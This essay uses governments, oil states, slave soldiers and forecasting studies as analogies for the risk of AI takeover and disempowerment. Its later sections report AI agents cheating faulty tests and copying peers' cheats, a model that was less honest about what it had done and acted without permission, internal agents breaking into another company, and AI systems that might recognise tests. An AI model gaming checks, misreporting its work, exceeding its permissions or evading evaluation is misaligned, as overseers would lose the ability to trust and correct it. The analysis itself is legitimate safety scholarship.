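One reply to Katja Grace's argument about corporations is that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and the greatest danger should come from the most powerful agents. Suppose the inhabitants of a twin planet, where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family, asked people on Earth whether large organisations were safe. It would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

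Grace's argument allows for humans losing control either suddenly or gradually, and governments have moved partway toward both. They have built weapons that could cause rapid destruction, and some have gained almost complete control over the people they ruled. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Those who make this reply think technology could change both, though they do not consider it likely. They also suspect that corporations look harmless partly because governments would never allow one to own nuclear weapons. They conclude that the record of governments could support either side.

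That verdict seems right for the record as a whole, but governments have treated people best where those people could vote, strike, sue, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, and worst where they could do none of these things. This counts against the view that any agent much more powerful than individuals must escape their control. It also gives little support to the hope that a powerful agent will behave well by nature, because the same institutions that served voters at home bombed or starved people elsewhere.

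People took a long time to gain the control they have over their governments. In Britain, 239 years passed between the Bill of Rights and the first law that let women vote on the same terms as men. People learned which powers to constrain largely by being harmed by the ones they hadn't, and they could try again because no failure was final. They could also bargain, because even the harshest ruler needed some of them to pay taxes, work and fight.

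## Oil states and rulers who need their people less

AI might remove much of a government's need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Some governments already need their people less than others do, because they live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. These states offer a partial test of what happens to people when their rulers can do without them.

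### How oil changes the bargain

An oilfield needs engineers, a pipeline and a port, but not a healthy and educated public. Oil revenue also makes refusing to pay taxes less effective as a protest. If a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes and a third of its taxpayers refuse to pay, it loses 30% of its revenue and will probably have to negotiate. If taxes provide only 10% of its revenue, the same protest costs it about 3%.

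*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects several explanations of how oil might keep a dictator in power. People who pay little tax may not demand the representation that taxpayers demanded in early modern England. The ruler can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and keep businesses and associations dependent on the state so that no independent opposition forms. Oil can pay for a larger army and secret police. A country can also get rich from oil without its people becoming more educated or moving into skilled work, changes that tend to give people confidence and bargaining power.

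Some evidence supports the link with taxes. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. Jordan relied partly on foreign aid, and when aid fell in the 1980s, its people pressed harder for representation. But Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had often caused revolts but had rarely led people to demand a say in government.

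### Whether oil holds back democracy

Ross tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score varied with fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and how democratic the country had already been. By his estimate, a country whose fuel exports equal 40% of GDP would score about 1.4 points lower than an otherwise similar country that exported no fuel.

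However, oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can account for lasting differences by using fixed effects, which means comparing each country with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their challenge on this problem. Using data going back to 1800, they followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general resource curse, scholars' name for the harm that oil or mineral wealth may do to a country.

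Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that an effect could not have shown up during most of those two centuries. No country produced much oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If the theory is right, oil should have begun to protect dictators only when the money reached them.

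The timing fits, since dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy in the same period, so the oil states' gains are not evidence against a curse.

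Andersen and Ross reran their opponents' statistical model, keeping its fixed effects but letting the effect of oil change around 1980, and found that oil hindered democracy after that point. The size of the effect is less certain. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. The drop is 4.7 points if the change is dated to 1984 instead of 1980. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change.

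Later research mostly supports them. Lall filled in missing data statistically and again found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* relies on geology, which rulers don't choose, and finds that oil impedes democracy and makes governments worse at collecting taxes. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that fifteen years after production peaked, democracy scores were about nine percentage points above the trend, mainly in countries that passed their peak after 1980. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined many earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide that varied a good deal between regions.

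Some scholars still think the pattern comes from particular events in the Middle East and North Africa, where many oil states are. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report no consensus on whether a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian governments. Andersen and Ross likewise cite studies in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic. This difference matters because people often worry that AI will erode existing democracies.

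### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Life under a dictator who doesn't need your taxes can vary widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two small countries that were desperately poor in the 1970s and later earned similar amounts from oil and gas.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Sultan Qaboos, 1970–2020 | Teodoro Obiang, since 1979 |
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 a year | Just over $8,000 a year |
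| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Average fall per year | 7.1% | 2.2% |

Qaboos built schools and clinics across the country. In Equatorial Guinea a small circle around Obiang took most of the money, and most people remained very poor. Part of the gap in child deaths is due to timing, since Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea didn't produce much oil until the 1990s. But Equatorial Guinea's child death rate in 2010 was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, most of which was far poorer.

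Eibl and Hertog think the rulers' fears explain the difference. When Qaboos deposed his father in 1970, rebels controlled much of the southern province of Dhofar. He fought them with British help, but also offered pardons and public services to win people over. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 new government jobs. Obiang faced no comparable rebellion, and for years he relied on Moroccan soldiers to guard him.

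So Omanis had some influence because they could threaten their ruler, even though he hardly needed their taxes. That influence got them clinics and jobs but not the power to replace him. Writers on AI sometimes miss this distinction between material benefits and political power. Most Omanis and Saudis are fairly comfortable but have very little say in how they are governed, yet *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI systems, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

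### Norway, Botswana and towns in Brazil

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years. It had honest officials, independent courts and newspapers that watched the government. It put much of the oil income into a national fund, now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The political scientist Terry Karl adds that Norway was already rich enough not to need a new source of revenue, so its politicians were under less pressure to spend the money quickly.

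Botswana is the other standard example of success, named beside Norway in van der Ploeg's *Natural Resources* (2011). It became independent in 1966, a year before geologists found its first big diamond deposit. Its chiefs had long discussed public business in open assemblies where men could criticise them, and its first president, Seretse Khama, persuaded the tribes to give their mineral rights to the state, so no region had a reason to fight over the mines. By 1995 mineral exports were worth 35% of GDP, the highest share in Ross's data. Botswana has held regular elections throughout, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and left office peacefully. But diamonds may be less dangerous than oil, since recent studies, according to Andersen and Ross, link oil but not other minerals with fewer transitions to democracy.

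Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but larger comparisons show a similar pattern. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted average of countries that had resembled it before its oil boom but had no boom of their own. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than the average they were compared with, but those that had been highly democratic before the boom did not.

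The cleanest test so far is *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026), which studied 939 Brazilian municipalities that received royalties from offshore oil. A formula based on geography, population and world prices sets the payments, so mayors can't influence them, and the wells are too far out to affect local business. The study measured the strength of local institutions by the tax each municipality collected in 2000 as a share of its economy. Where institutions were weak, a large increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points. Mayors there hired more people and spent more on their campaigns. Where institutions were strong, the money had no detectable effect.

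This is good evidence that the order of events matters, although a mayor using public money to win re-election is very different from a dictator. The measure also doesn't show why the order matters. Municipalities that collect more tax may have better auditors, or their residents may watch the budget more closely because they pay for it. If the residents' attention is the reason, the protection could fade once they stop paying taxes.

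Good institutions aren't always necessary, either. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) describes how Timor-Leste, one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, became a stable democracy despite starting without them. It credits the leaders' beliefs and popularity, the lack of a dominant faction and help from abroad. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts, but Guyana only began pumping oil in 2019, and a few years is a short time to judge.

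### From oil to AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use rentier states in an argument about society as a whole. They argue that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could.

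AI could weaken both reasons. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one with automated police and soldiers would not have to worry about people refusing orders. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has nobody left to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology.

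This could happen without anyone planning it, because competition favours those who automate, and the companies that gain can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide very little, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Either outcome, if permanent, would be a takeover by slow displacement.

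*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits or can threaten those in power, and that schools and decent wages will no longer pay for themselves once AI can do the work. An earlier essay by Laine, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, makes the same point about labour-replacing AI in general. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that the curse has begun if taxes on AI companies provide a share of government revenue similar to that of oil in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country.

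Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because AI keeps improving, doesn't run out and could replace the officials and soldiers whom oil states still need. They see two ways out: institutions strong enough to share the gains, as in Norway, and an economy that keeps human work valuable. They don't trust Oman's approach, in which the ruler makes concessions under threat, because he can withdraw them later, and surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat.

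Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, are less sure that the state would be the one to gain. They start from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which state and society keep each other in balance, and note that technology has shifted that balance before. Factories brought many workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and collective bargaining.

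AGI could shift the balance of power between governments and their people in either direction. AI officials would be cheap and consistent, so governments would come under pressure to hand most decisions to them. These officials could also enforce every minor rule that human officers now overlook. But if citizens, companies and criminals adopted AI faster than the government did, the state could become too weak to keep order. Oil states offer no good parallel for this danger, because their oil money usually goes to the government first. Much therefore depends on who owns the AI systems and collects the income from them.

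### Objections to the comparison

In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one critic objected that oil sits in the ground, while AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors, so their owners aren't rentiers. A defender replied that the comparison is about incentives, and that AI need not behave like a resource in other ways. That seems right as far as governments are concerned. A state that taxes ten competing AI companies still gets its money from AI and not from its people. Competition could help people by making AI services cheap, but that wouldn't give them power over the government.

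*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This assumption matters because if AI stopped improving when it could do half of all jobs, governments would still need people for the other half, and the closest historical cases would be countries like Norway that get part of their income from oil. The argument that people would lose control altogether depends on AI being able to replace them nearly everywhere, including in the army and the police.

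Another difficulty is that governments already look after many people they don't need. Retired people in rich democracies rarely work and don't fight in wars, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budget, mainly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine can accept this, since they count votes as a form of power. But the example shows that a legal right can protect people who have nothing to sell, at least while others obey the law.

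*Position* urges governments to tax AI and share the proceeds before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax would help pay for pensions and unemployment benefits, but it would also make governments depend on AI for their income, and this kind of dependence causes the trouble in oil states. The tax would be safer if citizens had a legal claim to part of the revenue. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it face angry voters.

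### Where the comparison falls short

No oil state has been able to do without people. In the autumn of 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah and cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to under one million by the end of the year. The Shah had one of the largest armies in the region, paid for with oil, but many soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 its generals declared it neutral. Oil states also need foreigners to buy their oil, which gives other governments some influence over them. An AI system that ran the oilfields, the army and the factories would remove most of these dependencies, so full automation could probably reduce rulers' need for people further than oil has.

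The Gulf states come closest to an automated economy, because foreigners do most of the work. They make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Citizens receive secure jobs, free health care and cheap housing, while the foreign workers can't vote and may have to leave when their contracts end. The citizens' comfort may not show that people would be looked after in an AI economy, because the ruling families share ancestry, religion and marriage ties with the citizens and still draw many of their officers from among them. The economy depends on the foreign workers, yet they have fewer rights than the citizens, so being needed isn't enough to protect people. They also have to be hard to replace and able to organise.

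The strongest reason for hope is that many countries already have elections, courts and a free press, as Norway did before its oil boom and Oman did not. The evidence suggests that these institutions usually survive an oil boom. However, Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people to work. No democracy has ever stopped needing its citizens, so there is no evidence that democratic institutions would survive if one did. They are therefore more likely to last while AI replaces some workers than after it has replaced nearly all of them, and it would be safer to strengthen them early.

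### Rule by a few people and rule by AI

Oil has no goals, so in every rentier state some person or group decides how to spend the money. These cases are therefore mainly evidence about what a few people might do if they controlled AI systems that obeyed them. Some humans would still be in control, so this would not be a takeover in the sense of humanity losing control, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if the rest of humanity lost its freedom and prospects for good. But because such rulers would be human, they would want a habitable planet, most would care about some other people, and they would grow old and die. The deaths of rulers have given many countries a chance to change course.

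Rule by AI would not have these safeguards. The systems themselves would decide how to use the income, and misaligned ones might have no use for people. Drago and Laine write mostly about human rulers who need their people less. When a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that it avoided the risk of extinction, the reply was that the case for making AI safe holds even if one considers only smaller catastrophes. Kulveit and colleagues cover both dangers and think that human rule of this kind could lead to rule by AI. For example, a president who relies on AI for advice, laws and security might keep the title while the systems make the decisions.

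## How a superintelligence would differ from a government

Governments depend on people for taxes and work, and they are also made up of people, who think no faster than anyone else, disagree with one another and eventually die. A superintelligence might have none of these limits. However, developers can test and change an AI system in ways that are impossible with a government. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* draws lessons for superintelligence from the history of states, and these differences affect how many of those lessons apply.

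### Orders that people can refuse

Rulers depend on people who can refuse orders, as the tsar's soldiers did in 1917. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals alarmed the public, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

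Refusal can also spread. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage. In another version, two apparent volunteers who secretly worked for Milgram refused to go on, and only 4 out of 40 real volunteers continued to the end.

*AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that AI systems could take over the work of those people. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might then stage a coup without much help, even in an established democracy.

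AI systems might refuse too. In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that people usually reserve this kind of conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments. The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic intends, but not of what a much more capable system would do under pressure.

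Replacing many people with copies of one AI system also changes the odds that an illegal order is carried out. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If 50 copies of one system replace them and all respond alike, the chance is 90%. These figures are invented, and real officers influence one another. Identical copies would also make a coup harder if the system reliably refused. But a misaligned superintelligence would act on its own plans, not on orders, so the history of soldiers refusing orders is falsely reassuring about that danger.

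### Speed

A government that hires more people can do more things at once, but it can't think faster. The same is true of companies. As AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out, no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. Adding people also doesn't always improve the quality of thought, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

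An AI system that thought 100 times faster than a person would do nearly two years of thinking in a week. Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass its first law restraining the East India Company. People facing a fast system might have to respond before they had agreed on what was happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone knows how costly this is. Similarly, even a fast AI system would have to wait for builders to finish a factory.

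But some kinds of harm don't require anyone to build anything physical. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Governments are therefore a poor guide to how fast events could move inside computer networks, though they are a better guide to changes that need new factories, laws or habits. Slammer had no intelligence and people soon cleaned it up, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence could gain lasting control that quickly.

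### Copies of one system

Raising and educating a new official takes about twenty years, whereas an AI company can start another copy of a system as soon as it has a free computer. Officials also have private ambitions, and those of the East India Company weakened it by trading on their own account. Copies of an AI might have no such separate interests, and Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* suggests that they could cooperate perfectly, unlike the employees of a company.

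Whether copies of a superintelligence would cooperate depends on their goals. If the system's goal is to cover the Earth in strawberries, every copy shares it. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies are rivals for the same computers.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how copies affect one another. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents running on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code to fool the test, which its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

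Cheating spread even when no particular agent's success was rewarded. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no work was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

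The results count against the idea that copies always act alike, since the same model behaved very differently depending on what it had seen. They also count against the hope that a large group of agents will correct its members' mistakes. The agents resembled Milgram's volunteers in both respects, so AI agents may differ less from human officials than they first seem to. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Copying a forbidden shortcut is also very different from working together for years to take power. If copies of a superintelligence did share a long-term goal, they would not have the private quarrels that have ruined many human conspiracies.

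### Rulers who die

Even the most secure dictator grows old. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and before the end of the month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. None of them had dared to propose this while he was alive.

But a ruler's death changes less than this example suggests. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92% of cases. Stalin's party stayed in power for 38 years after his death. A ruler's death often gives a government a chance to change its policies, but elections and revolts do more to replace governments.

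Software does not age, so an AI system in control could keep the same goals indefinitely. It would also have no heirs to fight over its position unless it built them. For now, though, companies replace AI models much more often than countries replace governments. People have a long record of outliving bad governments, but that gives little reason to expect them to outlive an AI system that has already taken control. The record may, however, understate how easily people can replace a system that has not yet done so.

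### Rivals of similar strength

Governments and companies face rivals that can hire people as clever as their own. According to Arbital, much of the pressure on a company also falls on individuals. For example, a chief executive who has a competitor murdered may go to prison even if the company profits. An AI system might have no rivals of equal ability and no members whom anyone could threaten with prison.

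The size of a superintelligence's lead over its rivals would matter a lot. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, its people were tired of war, and the Soviet army was enormous. In Arbital's scenario, an AI project is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its system begins to speed up its own development. If the system did research 30 times faster than people, those two months would equal five years of ordinary work. The factor of 30 is invented, but the example illustrates how a lead of a few months could become a large technological advantage, provided that the work did not have to wait for slow experiments or new factories.

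Governments would probably not stand by while this happened. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* criticizes people who work on AI for imagining a contest between companies in which governments play little part. If the winning company wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, it would have to control every government on Earth, and they would resist. This is a good objection to plans in which one company quietly wins, but it applies less well to a superintelligence that hides its intentions or that a government itself is running.

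AI systems could also watch one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw the cheats copied them, even though the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they had seen a cheat and no warning, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 after a second. Well-designed checks between AIs might therefore work. But the AIs in these experiments had roughly equal ability, so the results don't show whether weaker AIs could restrain a much stronger one.

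### Testing and retraining

Comparing AI to governments overstates the danger, at least while people remain in charge of training, because developers can test, inspect and retrain their systems.

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had not met the company's standards, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reported. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* explains that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was less honest about what it had done and more likely to press ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI found these faults and gave up a product it had hoped to launch within weeks.

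But a system can do harm before its release. Mint also reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents that were supposed to be doing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI never meant to release, so a decision not to sell a model would not have prevented them.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety if a system can tell when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Suppose a safe AI system passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous one passes 10% of the time, the safe system is 9.5 times as likely to pass. If the dangerous one recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the safe system is only about 1.06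 times as likely to pass, so developers learn almost nothing from a pass. A failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's is much more informative, because a system trying to hide its faults would have no reason to fail.

The experiments on cheating suggest another weakness, since testing a model alone would have missed most of what it did in a team. Bowkis adds that a small failure rate is a serious concern when one failure could be catastrophic. Retraining also requires developers to still control the computers a system runs on. OpenAI's decision shows that people can find and act on faults in today's models, but not that they could do so with a system that understood their tests better than they did.

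### Values learned from human writing

A finance ministry's aims come from laws, budgets and the interests of the people in charge. AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about kindness, fairness and cruelty, so a model might absorb more of what people value than an institution does.

People have also written a great deal about conquest and fraud. Vaid expected the agents to follow their peers partly because language models also learn human conformity. Some agents explained their cheating by noting that it was described as "acceptable" in the team's record. Their instructions prohibited cheating, but they still did what the group seemed to allow.

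A government still has one advantage over an AI system, because its members share basic human needs and affections with the people they govern. This guarantees some common interest, which an AI system might lack even if it had read everything ever written about those needs and affections. An AI system could therefore have better values than the average government or worse values than any government in history. The record of states does little to show which is more likely. The good behavior of current models is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would have good values, because developers may train it quite differently.

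### The charge that "AI is different" excuses everything

There are so many differences that it is easy to find one to dismiss an unwelcome comparison. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay, objects that people who fear AI do this constantly. When told that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When told that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one goal, they reply that a more intelligent system would find something to pursue. When told that a shortage of computing power will limit how fast AI can improve itself, they reply that a cleverer system would find a way round it.

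The essay objects that no evidence can count against such replies. Their defenders place superintelligence outside every reference class, assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle, and describe the system so vaguely that it can differ from a past case in whatever way they need. This would explain how people who agree on the facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. The essay adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with archives to consult, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

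A commenter who claimed to be an AI agent called Luci, and who admitted to having a stake in the matter, replied that the objection works equally well against people who are confident that AI resembles past cases. Luci argued that if nobody can predict an unprecedented system, we should be very uncertain, and with so much at stake, that is a reason for caution. Another reader defended reasoning from mechanisms, arguing that nobody should infer that AI won't automate all mental work just because electricity and television didn't. AI has a clear way to do it, which television never had.

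A similar dispute concerns technology as a whole. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares fears of human extinction with what farming did to hunter-gatherers, whose way of life ended although humanity survived. *The technology bucket error* answers that "all technology" is not a valid reference class, because it covers too many unlike things. *AI is not normal technology* argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a change can be slow and still be entirely new in kind.

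Mechanisms have sometimes been a better guide than precedent. In 1939 no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, but physicists thought one could, because a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to split others. Experiments that spring confirmed that it released more than one. But forecasts based on mechanisms can also fail. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because population growth would outrun the food supply. Famines did occur, but not on that scale, partly because farmers were growing much more productive kinds of wheat and rice. The physicists could measure the release of neutrons, which their forecast depended on most, whereas Ehrlich had to guess how much food farmers would be able to grow.

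### A fair test for a difference

These examples, together with Bartha's tests for analogies, suggest when a difference should count. Bartha's tests already exclude one that leaves the cause of the past outcome alone. A difference that nobody can check could excuse any conclusion. And someone who looks for differences only in unwelcome cases will end up with a biased collection. A difference therefore deserves full weight if it meets three conditions:

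1. It changes the cause of the past outcome.
2. People can check whether it is real, at least in part, by experiment or observation.
3. Whoever relies on it applies it to comforting and alarming cases alike.

The fact that AI systems run on silicon fails the first condition, because being made of carbon isn't why soldiers refuse orders. The claim that a superintelligence would find a way fails the second unless someone says what the way is. Sceptics and worried writers can both fail the third. A sceptic who dismisses the extinction of the mammoths because AI systems don't eat meat should also give up the comforting example of cattle, which people keep alive largely to eat. A worried writer who sets aside the history of soldiers' mutinies because AI needs no soldiers has to ask whether it would need allies like the Tlaxcalans, without whom Cortés could not have won.

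A difference between a superintelligence and a government may be real even if nobody can check it yet, so an estimate of the risk should allow for both possibilities. Suppose past cases suggest a 2% risk, an untested mechanism would raise it to 40%, and someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the mechanism works. Their estimate should be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2%, or 13.4%. The sceptic in the essay is in effect setting the 30% chance to 0%, and the most confident pessimists are setting it to 100%.

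### Coerced people and the Mamluks

People have long controlled others by force. For centuries, Sparta controlled the helots, a conquered people who farmed its land and greatly outnumbered the Spartans. In 1791, the French colony of Saint-Domingue had about half a million enslaved people, who outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one. They revolted that August and in 1804 founded Haiti, the only lasting state produced by a revolt of plantation slaves.

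The enslaved were as intelligent as their masters, so intelligence did not decide who was in control. The masters had the weapons and could call on an army, and they worked to keep the enslaved from organising. Several states in the American South made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Thucydides, the Athenian historian, wrote that the Spartans once invited the helots to choose those who had served best in war, as if to free them, and then secretly killed about 2,000. The Spartans apparently thought the ablest and boldest helots were the most likely to rebel.

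Masters restricted enslaved people's access to knowledge, tools and ways to communicate, while AI companies give all three to their systems to make them useful. This difference matters because the restrictions helped masters keep control, and anyone with access to the systems can check it. Reassuring differences have to be counted by the same standard. Masters ruled partly through the fear of pain and of losing one's family, which an AI system may not feel. But such a system may also have no longing for freedom, which was the main reason enslaved people rebelled.

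Egypt's rulers armed people they had bought as slaves. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, had them trained as cavalry and housed them together on an island in the Nile. These soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". They had no relatives in Egypt and depended on the sultan for everything, so he expected them to be more loyal than local troops. They were loyal to him, but he died in November 1249, during a French invasion. A few months later the Mamluks helped defeat the invaders. The new sultan, Turanshah, began giving the Mamluks' posts to his own followers, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. One of their commanders soon took the throne, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

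The Mamluks had no advantage in intelligence, but they were able to take power because they were armed, had trained together and the dynasty depended on them for its safety. Years of careful upbringing had made them loyal to one master and to each other, but not to their master's heir. An AI system that ran a country's defences would be in a similar position, and its developers would have to make sure it stayed loyal in circumstances they had not trained it for. However, Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers for some four centuries before 1250, and many of those soldiers never seized a throne, so we can't judge from this case how often such control fails.

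*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes avoiding this kind of conflict by giving AI systems legal rights. It argues that if the systems have their own aims but no lawful way to pursue them, people will have to keep trying to outwit the systems indefinitely, and that rights would give the systems a reason to trade and keep the peace. The Mamluks support part of this argument, since they struck when a new ruler, Turanshah, threatened what they had. But they were normally freed after their training, and many already had pay, rank and land. Their rights gave them something to lose, but their weapons also let them take power.

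## How forecasters have turned these cases into probabilities

People who argue from extinctions, conquests and governments seldom say how much each case should count. Some forecasters have come closer, because researchers asked them for the probability of an AI disaster and then for their reasons. The forecasters fall into two groups whose typical answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they start from different historical cases.

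### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. Eighty were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments on world events, and 89 were experts. They forecast and discussed the risks in four stages, and were rewarded for sharing good arguments as well as for accuracy.

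The tournament defined a catastrophe as at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) restates the median forecasts for AI.

| Forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 12% | 3% |
| Median superforecaster | 2.13% | 0.38% |

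Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every danger, but the gap was much wider for AI. Four months of discussion hardly narrowed it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when a forecast was too distant for them to be embarrassed by being wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

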